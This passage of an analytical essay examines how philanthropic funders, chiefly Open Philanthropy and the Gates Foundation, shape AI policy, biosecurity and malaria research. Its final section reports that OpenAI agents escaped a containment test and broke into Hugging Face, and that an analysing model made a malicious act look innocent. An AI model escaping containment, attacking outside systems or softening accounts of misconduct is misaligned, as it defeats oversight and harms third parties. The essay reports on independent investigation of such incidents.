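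Lawmakers also continued to take up the other subjects. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, and one of the bills before Congress would make chatbots check their users' ages. The fear that lawmakers would have time for only one kind of risk looks exaggerated in hindsight, though Congress might have acted sooner on bias or privacy without the fellows.

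Levine replied that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while Horizon's founders were still consultants to Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this wording in 2023.

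The replies and the document are compatible. An invitation like that affects who applies, so the first group may have leaned towards the donor's concerns even if nobody asked applicants about them. Levine also said Open Philanthropy funded many people in AI policy who did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

### The alleged conflict with AI companies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He thought Horizon's case was worse because of the funder's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

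Stretton called this the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which overstates it, because a grantmaker funded the fellows and they did not work for AI companies, although the one in Blumenthal's office recently had. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Those are fair answers to a charge of personal greed, but they do not settle whether a grantmaker should pay for congressional staff while one of its officers helps run a company that Congress may regulate.

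The critics expected AI companies to gain most from licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could qualify for a licence, so licensing would entrench them. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems.

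Raji and Levine were thinking of different competitors. A start-up with a small model benefits if only the largest models need a licence. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would need the same licence as OpenAI, with less money to pay for it. A licensing law could therefore help small firms while protecting the leaders from their nearest rivals. The companies with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Congress has not passed a licensing law.

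David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest demand for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He suspected that Horizon served to mask the link to Open Philanthropy. Horizon lists its fellows and their hosts on its website, but someone who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had to look up Horizon and then its funders to learn where the salary came from.

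### The gifts to RAND

Besides funding fellows, donors can reach Congress by funding research and testimony, on which Open Philanthropy has spent far more. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also records a $2.5 million gift on the same terms, which Matheny divided between a technology policy training programme and a fund for research to help policymakers.

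Matheny knew several of the parties well. He was the founding director of CSET, where Zwetsloot also worked, and later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a role in which a RAND spokesperson said he had no financial interest.

An unconditional gift partly protects the recipient's independence, because the donor has no control over what the recipient studies or concludes. But Open Philanthropy gave the $2.5 million because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, and a donor has little need to steer someone it chose for his judgement. The gift also left the spending to Matheny's discretion, so other RAND researchers who wanted to study something else had to persuade him rather than the donor.

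Some of RAND's contact with Congress is well documented. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", that it was not a RAND report and that the recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted to keep the document private because it was not final. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony, including Alstott's, had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny also recommended licensing, to a House committee and in the Washington Post.

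RAND denied that the money had affected its advice and said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis. The dates give the denial some support, since Alstott had shown his proposal to dozens of staffers by 19 April and so had probably formed his views before the April grant could have had much effect. The money may have given more influence to people who already agreed with the donor, which can still sway a debate even though it is not epistemic capture.

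The best evidence of influence on the executive branch comes from Matheny. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export limits and an important executive action that the White House was due to take within days. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month. Matheny was in a good position to know, but as the head of RAND he also had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. "Informed" could mean that officials adopted RAND's wording or that they read a briefing and did what they had already planned.

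### The shortage of technical staff

Horizon's defenders say it fills a gap that Congress itself made. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports, overseen by a board of legislators that gave each party equal weight. Republicans abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving it, thinks a replacement would now cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has built up a science team of more than 100 people since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers it only a partial replacement.

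Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional aides come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". His organisation trains such aides and has hosted Horizon fellows, so he has an interest in the shortage of expertise. But Kosar, who sees outside fellowships as broadly useful, also asked why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot similarly told Politico that he wanted government offices to have permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists would not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

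The fellowship model predates Horizon. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, copied his programme from one that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation runs for medical professionals, and has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices in 11 years, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Zwetsloot and Levine both cited TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science as examples of other groups that fund fellows. Both groups were placing fellows long before Horizon existed, so the comparison holds. However, they are no longer entirely independent of Horizon, which has given TechCongress $240,000 and the association $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

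### Whether a fellow has changed a bill

Fellows do work on legislation. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that she had worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report. An early Open Philanthropy page about its fellowship listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks applicants could expect. Working on a bill is weak evidence of influence, though, because a fellow may draft exactly what the senator asked for.

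To show that a donor's money changed a bill through a fellow, a researcher would need to show that a provision came from the fellow, which drafts and emails could establish, and that the office would not have adopted it anyway. The researcher would also need to show that the provision reflected what the donor wanted, rather than the fellow's own expertise or the senator's existing position. Otherwise, the evidence would show only that the fellow had done useful work for the office.

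In the closest published case, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The act would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip sales to China, so the act suited people close to Horizon's first donor. Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

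Silence proves nothing, and the obvious alternative explanation is that supporters of a hard line on China want the same limits for military reasons. Banks's office had already joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's in writing letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, but the fellow was in the office when it drafted them, so they cannot be used to tell the fellow's views from Banks's. Banks's record on China before the fellow arrived would be a better test.

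The Examiner found firmer evidence about two other fellows. Horizon's profile of one, who worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says her work included "supporting export controls". The other studied these controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay on in government. These profiles show fellows working on a policy that effective altruists like, but neither describes a decision that the fellows changed. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

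Comparing offices might give better evidence than individual cases. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices try to hire a fellow and fail. If offices that hosted fellows went on to sponsor more bills on catastrophic AI risk than offices that were turned down, the difference would be hard to attribute to the senators' prior interest in AI. But the numbers are small. If 6 of 15 offices with fellows sponsored such a bill, compared with 3 of 15 that were turned down, the rate would be double, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time even if fellows had no effect. A useful study would need many more offices, or detailed evidence from a few.

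No one has publicly shown that a Horizon fellow changed a bill, and an outsider would struggle to show it even if it had happened. Edward Hammond got the gene drive emails because North Carolina's records law covers state universities. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not Congress, so nobody can demand a senator's drafts in the same way.

The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures' reported reluctance to fund some right-of-centre AI advocacy has therefore not kept fellows it helped to fund out of Republican offices. The split makes a party-political motive less likely, but it is little evidence for or against influence on AI policy, because a donor who wanted lasting rules would also want allies in both parties.

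### Fellows and company lobbying

AI companies spend far more than Horizon does to influence Washington. The table compares Horizon's spending with the companies' lobbying spending, from Transformer, and with the election money reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026). A super PAC is a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

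| Who spends | On what | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | All its programmes and running costs | $5.2 million | 2024 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Lobbying | $6 million | 2025 |
| Google | Lobbying | $16.5 million | 2025 |
| Meta | Lobbying | $26 million | 2025 |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC that tech investors back | Candidates who favour lighter, national AI rules | Up to $125 million planned | 2026 |
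| Meta's own political groups | State elections | $65 million planned | 2026 |
| Public First, a super PAC that AI safety advocates started | Candidates who favour stricter rules | $50 million goal, including $20 million from Anthropic | 2026 |

The four companies spent $48.5 million on lobbying, about nine times what Horizon spent the year before. Much of Meta's and Google's share went to subjects other than AI, so the ratio for AI lobbying alone is lower. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent only slightly more than Horizon.

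Horizon is also only a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on policy. The grants to CSET and the two 2023 gifts to RAND total $112.5 million, or an average of $22.5 million a year from 2019 to 2023, which is not far below what Meta spent on lobbying. The comparison is imprecise because think tanks spend much of their money on research unrelated to AI legislation, and the lobbying figures omit whatever the companies give to think tanks.

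A fellow costs Horizon about $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, so Meta's lobbying budget would pay for more than 170 of them. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting with a senator's staff, whereas a fellow is on the staff and can advise the senator on what the lobbyist said. Unlike a lobbyist, however, a fellow takes instructions from the senator rather than from the funder. A dollar spent on a fellow may therefore bring more access than a dollar spent on lobbying, but much less control over how the fellow uses that access.

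Corporate lobbying is more transparent than Horizon's funding. Companies that lobby must disclose what they spend, and it is clear whose interests their lobbyists represent. Horizon reported no lobbying in its 2022 tax filing and does not have to name its donors publicly.

The two sides also overlap. Anthropic, an AI company, gave Public First $20 million, almost four times Horizon's annual budget, to support stricter rules.

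### Political attacks

The first prominent critics of Horizon were researchers who wanted Congress to do more about discrimination and privacy. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation repeated Politico's findings in 2023 but called the donor "left-wing" and pointed to Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts to Democrats. A later article in the Examiner, also a conservative outlet, focused on effective altruism and export controls.

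By September 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI risk before they lead to legislation. If so, it has not worked so far. In a poll they cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

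Critics treat effective altruists and their funders as a group with one opinion. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff has written, in a personal capacity, that the organisation has no single view of how likely a catastrophe is. But the same person credited most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and suggested chip export controls as one example. Critics could quote that in their favour, though the claim is about a whole field and does not mention any fellow's part in a decision.

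The hostility could affect Horizon because it can place fellows only in offices willing to take them. An administration that dislikes the programme's backers can keep Horizon's fellows out of federal agencies without a new law. In July 2026, two months before the Department of War's post, Horizon was recruiting for executive branch offices and listed that department among the places where its former fellows now work.

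## What happens when most of a field depends on one donor

Critics of Horizon's fellows worry that a donor's money reaches the people who write laws. It can also reach the independent experts lawmakers consult, because those experts and the colleagues who check their work need grants. Scientists have raised this concern about the Gates Foundation's role in malaria research, and people in biosecurity and AI safety have raised it about Open Philanthropy. Much of the evidence is testimony from people with something to gain or lose.

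### How dependence can turn into agreement

Research fields rely on insiders to check one another. Specialists review their colleagues' proposals, and some later referee the results or sit on the panels that advise governments. If one donor funds most of these specialists, the reviewers depend on the same donor as the applicant. A reviewer who finds fault with the donor's favourite project may worry about their own next grant, even if the donor would never hold the criticism against them.

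If even some of the experts who doubt a donor's approach stay quiet, outsiders can greatly overestimate the field's support for it. In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, 60 support the approach and 40 doubt it. If all the supporters speak up but only 10 of the doubters do, an official who consults the field will hear from 70 people, 86% of them in favour.

Over time the agreement can also become real. Suppose everyone speaks openly, but at each round of grants the donor renews 90% of the supporters and 60% of the doubters, perhaps because the supporters' proposals fit its plans better. After three rounds about 44 supporters and 9 doubters remain, so more than four-fifths of the field now backs the donor's approach, although nobody has changed their mind. The field loses the researchers who work on questions the donor doesn't fund, and they are the people best placed to say that the donor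 chose badly.

*The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* describes a similar process in policy. As a funder's network of partners grows, the option it prefers comes to look like a consensus, and the alternatives drop out of discussion. But a donor that backs good ideas will also end up among people who agree with it because the ideas are good. Agreement in a field with one main donor is therefore weaker evidence that a view is right than it looks, though it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

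### The Kochi memo

In February 2008 The New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. He argued that each therefore had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", as quoted in *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*. *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008) reports that he feared the foundation's dominance would weaken scientific peer review and could eliminate the WHO's policymaking role.

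The Gates Foundation had put $1.2 billion into malaria since 2000. It denied holding researchers captive and said it actively encouraged external review, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*.

Kochi was well placed to see the pressure, but he wasn't neutral, because he ran the programme whose authority the foundation seemed to threaten. He also disagreed with the foundation about how to fight malaria. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates had called for its eradication, a goal that hardly any experts thought achievable within decades. Kochi thought donors should spend the money on mosquito nets instead, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008).

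The eradication goal changed what the foundation paid scientists to study. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria*, the foundation put a lot of emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria but wouldn't stop the vaccinated person from catching it. Such a vaccine makes sense for ending malaria everywhere, but it is an odd priority for a donor who wants to keep this year's children alive. This is good evidence that the donor shaped the research agenda, but it doesn't show that the scientists distorted their findings.

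### The dispute over treating infants

Kochi's main example was intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi), in which babies get an antimalarial drug at routine vaccination visits whether or not they are infected. In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that IPTi cut malaria illness by 59%. Two years later the Gates Foundation paid for a consortium of researchers to test the treatment elsewhere and get it adopted as policy.

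In *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018) used documents and interviews with 29 people at the foundation, research institutions and on the WHO's staff and advisory panels to reconstruct the dispute that followed. In its plan, the consortium promised enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. One interviewee recalled that members called the decision day the "green line" and assumed that green meant go. WHO staff belonged to the consortium, and the unit that prepared the consortium's evidence for review was part of the WHO's malaria programme, which would judge that evidence.

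The WHO's experts recommended the treatment in October 2006. Early the next year, researchers running two trials in Ghana reported severe adverse reactions in some babies and a return of anaemia after treatment. The WHO cancelled its final review and reconvened the experts, who declined in October 2007 to recommend general use. By then the foundation had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, for an independent assessment. The institute concluded in July 2008 that the treatment deserved further investment. The WHO's experts endorsed the treatment in April 2009.

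The foundation could fairly cite that assessment as proof that it welcomed outside review. But several of D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees found it irritating, or even thought it undermined the WHO. A donor that can commission a second panel when the first one hesitates has an advantage over other parties to a dispute, even if the second panel is fair. The advantage probably didn't matter much here, since interviewees doubted that the assessment had affected the WHO's decision.

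If the foundation's money had corrupted the science, the trials it paid for might have reported better results than the others. *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*, by Oliveira Cruz and Walt, lists the main funders of eight trials connected with the consortium.

| Trial site | Main funders | Reduction in malaria illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ifakara, Tanzania | WHO | 59.4% |
| Tamale, Ghana | German government and the Charité hospital | 32.4% |
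| Navrongo, Ghana | British government | 30.3% |
| Kumasi, Ghana | German government | 20.7% |
| Kisumu, Kenya | Gates-funded consortium | 25.7% |
| Lambaréné, Gabon | Gates-funded consortium and German government | 22.6% |
| Manhiça, Mozambique | Gates-funded consortium and a Spanish bank's foundation | 20.8% |
| Korogwe and Same, Tanzania | Gates-funded consortium | −6.7% (no clear effect) |

The four trials that received consortium money found an average reduction of about 16%, and the other four found about 36%. Without the highest and lowest results, the averages are 23% and 28%. The trials used different drugs in places with different amounts of malaria and drug resistance, so the gap does not show that Gates funding lowered the results. But it gives no support to the idea that the funding inflated them. The scientists may have protected each other's work in other ways, such as by arguing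 too hard for its adoption.

The trials at Kumasi and Tamale, whose main funding came from Germany, produced the safety warnings that stopped the WHO's first recommendation. Because the trials had an independent source of money, the warnings didn't depend on Gates-funded researchers, who might eventually have found the same reactions.

Later evidence eased the worry. Across seven randomised trials, the treatment reduced malaria illness by about 30% and hospital admissions by 23%, with no severe adverse reactions, according to *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment*. The consortium had been broadly right that the treatment was useful, but it was less useful than the first trial had suggested.

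The WHO recommended the treatment in 2010, but for years afterwards Sierra Leone was the only country to use it on a large scale. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Senegal tried it but declined to adopt it. According to *Perception of Malaria Chemoprevention Interventions in Infants and Children*, their reasons included unconvincing results and the failure to involve policymakers from the start. The consortium had planned carefully for the WHO's approval but had apparently paid less attention to the governments that would have to use the treatment.

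D'Souza and Parkhurst compared this episode with one that went smoothly, the WHO's review of monthly preventive treatment for young children during the malaria season. The Gates Foundation also funded research on that treatment, but the researchers formed no official consortium and set no deadline for approval. By then, the WHO had also created a committee with a published membership list and terms of reference. One interviewee praised the researchers for looking carefully at "the various angles".

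The same donor paid for research in both cases, so its money alone can't explain the fight over preventive treatment for infants (IPTi). Better procedure may have made the difference, but the seasonal treatment also prevented about 75% of cases, compared with 30% for IPTi, and researchers had tested it in the places where governments would use it.

### The "Bill Chill"

Grantees may avoid criticising a donor even when it doesn't interfere with their results. Jeremy Youde, a political scientist at Portland State University, told Undark that the Gates Foundation's high reputation among health researchers may partly reflect a "Bill Chill", a reluctance to criticise a source of grants (*The Gates Foundation’s Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews*). Youde himself supports the foundation's spending on balance.

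The article is also evidence that Gates funding doesn't silence all criticism. Every university it mentions has received at least one Gates grant, yet academics at several of them criticised the foundation on the record. One was David McCoy, whose institute has Gates funding. In 2009 he and his colleagues published an analysis of more than 1,000 grants the foundation had made over the previous decade. Most recipients were in rich countries, and McCoy thinks the foundation favours technical products such as vaccines and drugs over problems such as poverty and poor access to care.

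Several recipients of large Gates grants for malaria programmes disputed McCoy's analysis in a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They objected that he had counted only the first recipients of the money, although some passed it on to institutions in poorer countries. The objection is sound, and the same problem affects counts of Target Malaria's money. But the letter also shows grantees defending their donor. Readers can take that into account because the writers disclosed their grants, though they can't tell whether other grantees shared McCoy's doubts and wrote nothing.

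### Biosecurity and the wrong risks

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, raised a similar worry about Open Philanthropy in 2019. The title of her essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would cause her field "to focus on the wrong risks". Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in biological catastrophes that could threaten civilisation, and Lentzos feared that its money would draw attention away from smaller but more likely dangers.

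Her charge was agenda capture, which can happen without anyone hiding an opinion. A young researcher who wants a job will study the subject where there are jobs. Within a few years, the field's conferences and advice to governments may reflect the donor's estimate of the risks, even though each researcher chose freely.

In Berger's view, donors should back causes that have neither a majority nor a market behind them. By that reasoning, it makes sense for a private funder to pay for work on rare catastrophes and leave ordinary outbreaks to health ministries. The argument is strong only if the new money adds researchers rather than moving them from other work.

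Researchers cannot tell which of these happened from the balance of topics in the field. Imagine 100 biosecurity researchers, 20 of whom study catastrophes. A donor pays for 50 more posts on catastrophes and fills them all with newcomers to the field. The other 80 researchers keep working on their own topics, but their share of the field falls from 80% to 53%. If the donor instead fills 10 of the posts with people from that group of 80, the share working on other topics falls to 50%. The two shares are nearly the same, yet only in the second case did anyone stop working on the likelier risks. To test Lentzos's worry, a researcher would have to follow people from job to job.

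The COVID-19 pandemic began within a year of the essay. It was much worse than a typical outbreak but much milder than the catastrophes that most interested Open Philanthropy, so both sides could cite it as evidence.

### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas it had funded through Open Philanthropy, including wild animal and invertebrate welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and support for the rationalist community, the movement for better reasoning in which much of AI safety began. Open Philanthropy's specialists had recommended grants in these areas. Tuna has said she trusts such specialists' judgement, but the withdrawal shows that they could choose only among causes the donors were willing to support.

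Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs a forum where much of this community meets, lost its access to Open Philanthropy money. Its head has publicly argued that the announcement misled people. A donor's withdrawal from an area suggests that a group working there could still get money for its other projects. By his account, a group linked to an unwelcome subject or set of people could lose all its funding, however good its other work. If he is right, a group that touches such a subject risks much more than one grant, and a prudent director would avoid it even if another donor paid for the work.

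He thinks the grantmaker never has to spell this out, because groups see who loses funding and avoid statements that might embarrass Moskovitz or strain his relationships. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because the grantmaker would be silent whether he was right or wrong. He called part of his account speculation about people with reason to hide their motives, and he conceded that there were exceptions to his list of researchers who could no longer get funding.

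Another critic of Open Philanthropy, who is more tolerant of political caution, said people in its circle habitually checked with others before saying anything in public. The critic also said Open Philanthropy had tried to stop some people, including some with little policy experience, from bluntly warning policymakers about the dangers of AI. The critic acknowledged that some of this gatekeeping may have prevented harm and that it had become less severe.

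Both critics said Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund right-of-centre policy work in the United States, and the first blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. In the debate that followed, one participant used an AI model to classify 151 grants from 2024. The model identified no grants to right-of-centre American groups and 11 grants for left-of-centre policy work, worth about 4% of the money.

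Ten of the 11 were for building more homes, global health and aid, or farm animals and substitutes for animal products. Calling those subjects left-wing is debatable, as another participant pointed out. The last was for the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank that the model described as centrist or centre-left. The count therefore supports the claim that conservative groups got nothing, but it doesn't show that the grantmaker favoured their opponents. It also doesn't show how many conservative groups applied or whether their proposals were good.

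Good Ventures argues that its giving is limited by the donors' attention and reputation as well as by money. A controversial grant takes up that attention and puts that reputation at risk, which could hurt their other causes. Moskovitz has said he wants more wealthy people to join in, so that applicants don't depend on him. This is a reasonable position for someone giving away his own fortune, and no grantee has a right to his money. But a refusal does more damage when few other donors could fund the work instead.

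Some defenders attributed Open Philanthropy's short list of technical AI safety grantees to its having only two grantmakers in that area and few organisations to fund. A staff that small may overlook unusual applicants without disliking them.

When some organisations avoid the main donor's money, others can become more dependent on it. According to Lightcone's head, METR and ARC, two AI research organisations, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. They therefore took a large part of other donors' money, leaving less for groups that the main donor had turned down. For example, if other donors have $20 million to give and two organisations take $12 million, $8 million is left for the rest of the field.

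### The "near-monoculture"

In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson criticized AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff attribute this partly to the influence of rationalist culture, which has a shared blog, its own standards of argument and a preference for settling questions by calculation. Two small institutes gave the field much of its early vocabulary, and critics say only a minority of their members had a technical background in AI.

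Open Philanthropy's money can't have created this culture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, were both studying the dangers of AI years before Tuna and Moskovitz began funding such work in 2015. Open Philanthropy may have spread the culture, however, by funding more people who shared it.

Lazar and Nelson objected that people in the field think too much alike, and rationalists did a great deal to shape that common outlook. Lightcone's head, complaining about the 2024 withdrawal, objects that the field's main donor has turned against many of those same rationalists. Ending their funding could make AI safety more varied if other kinds of researcher get the money, or it could replace one orthodoxy with a more cautious one. It's impossible to tell which from a list of grants, because two university researchers may agree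 with each other more than two rationalists do.

A shared outlook does more harm when evidence against it is slow to arrive. In the malaria dispute, further trials showed within a few years that the first result had been too optimistic. Campos and Schiff note that some risks that worry AI safety researchers may appear only in the future, which leaves the field with little feedback on whether its strategies work. Researchers can test many narrower claims about AI systems now, but a mistaken belief about the worst risks could last a long time if everyone who might challenge it has the same donor.

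### What a proper test would compare

Grantees have reason to praise their donor and people who lost a grant have reason to be angry with it, so more testimony from either group won't settle much. Complaints also come mostly from people without funding, who risk less by speaking.

One test would compare what people say publicly with what they say anonymously. People in a small field may not trust even an anonymous survey, but they might trust a list experiment. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Everyone in the first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this year", and reports only how many are true of them. The second group sees the same four plus "I have withheld criticism of a funder". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the second group has withheld criticism, though nobody can tell who.

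The method needs a large sample. With 100 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, that estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 28 points. A survey of AI safety researchers could probably detect widespread self-censorship, but not a modest difference between researchers with one donor and those with several. That difference matters more than the overall level, because researchers everywhere hold back some criticism of the people who pay them.

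The Good Ventures withdrawal offers a better test because it changed the funding rules on a known date. Researchers could collect publications from before and after June 2024, hide the authors' names and funders, and have readers with different views sort them by topic. Suppose groups that still depended on Open Philanthropy cut the share of their work on AI sentience from 10% to 4%, while groups with other donors went from 10% to 8%. A general loss of interest in the topic could not by itself explain the extra four-point fall in the first group. Researchers would need to count groups that lost their grants separately, since these may have stopped publishing on the subject only because they could not pay their staff.

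The fairest way to measure the effect of a grant itself is to compare applicants who narrowly won one with applicants who narrowly missed. The two groups should start with similar views and abilities, so a later difference in what they study or whom they criticise would be hard to attribute to the grantmaker's choice of people. Only the grantmaker knows who narrowly missed, so an outside team would need its cooperation, and preferably funding from another source.

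## Outside scrutiny of AI companies and the wealth that pays for it

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the agents' behaviour. The report was the closest thing the public got to an independent accident investigation, and private donors paid for most of it. Redwood's largest known donor has close ties to the holders of a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Much of the money that donors expect to give to such work will come from shares in the two companies.

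### Who paid the investigators

Redwood studies how people could keep control of AI systems that may be working against them. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and gave it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Asked about Redwood, Berger told Smith that some of the field's infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, names three more of Redwood's largest donors: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.

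METR, which tests the most advanced AI agents, has a wider range of donors. It names more than a dozen, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. The list also includes "many others" and some pooled funds, which mix several donors' money, so Coefficient Giving could still be supporting METR indirectly. METR's first large sum came in 2024 from a joint award with RAND, described in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024). In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

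METR does not accept money from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for assessing their risks. It also refuses gifts from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models, though it used to be less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also wrote that money mattered so much because METR competes with the companies for staff.

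Other evaluators set different limits on who funds them. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and also takes money from AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

METR and Redwood are connected through their staff. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. METR now lists Greenblatt among its staff. Cotra used to work for Coefficient Giving, which was also a major funder of another investigator's employer.

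Readers who complained on the forum LessWrong thought OpenAI had restricted the investigators too much. A suspicious reader could instead argue that this funder stood to gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

### What OpenAI supplied

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The team could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers. To get through the transcripts in time, the team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the attack. In at least one case, the analysis made a malicious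 act look more innocent than it was.

METR estimated that this analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at list prices, and OpenAI covered the cost. METR could have paid for it, since that is about 0.6% of what it had just raised in six months, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's offices and records. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR wrote that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

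One reader objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, because a company that disliked the findings could choose not to invite the authors back. This is a good objection, and more philanthropic money would not resolve it. A donor can pay investigators so that they don't need fees from a company, but it can't make the company answer their questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Unless a law requires audits, each company will decide how much of this access to grant.

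The arrangement is still better than the one used for gene drives, because OpenAI did not employ the people who investigated its agents. For gene drives, Open Philanthropy paid Target Malaria to study the ecological risks of Target Malaria's own mosquitoes.

### The claim of a coordinated campaign

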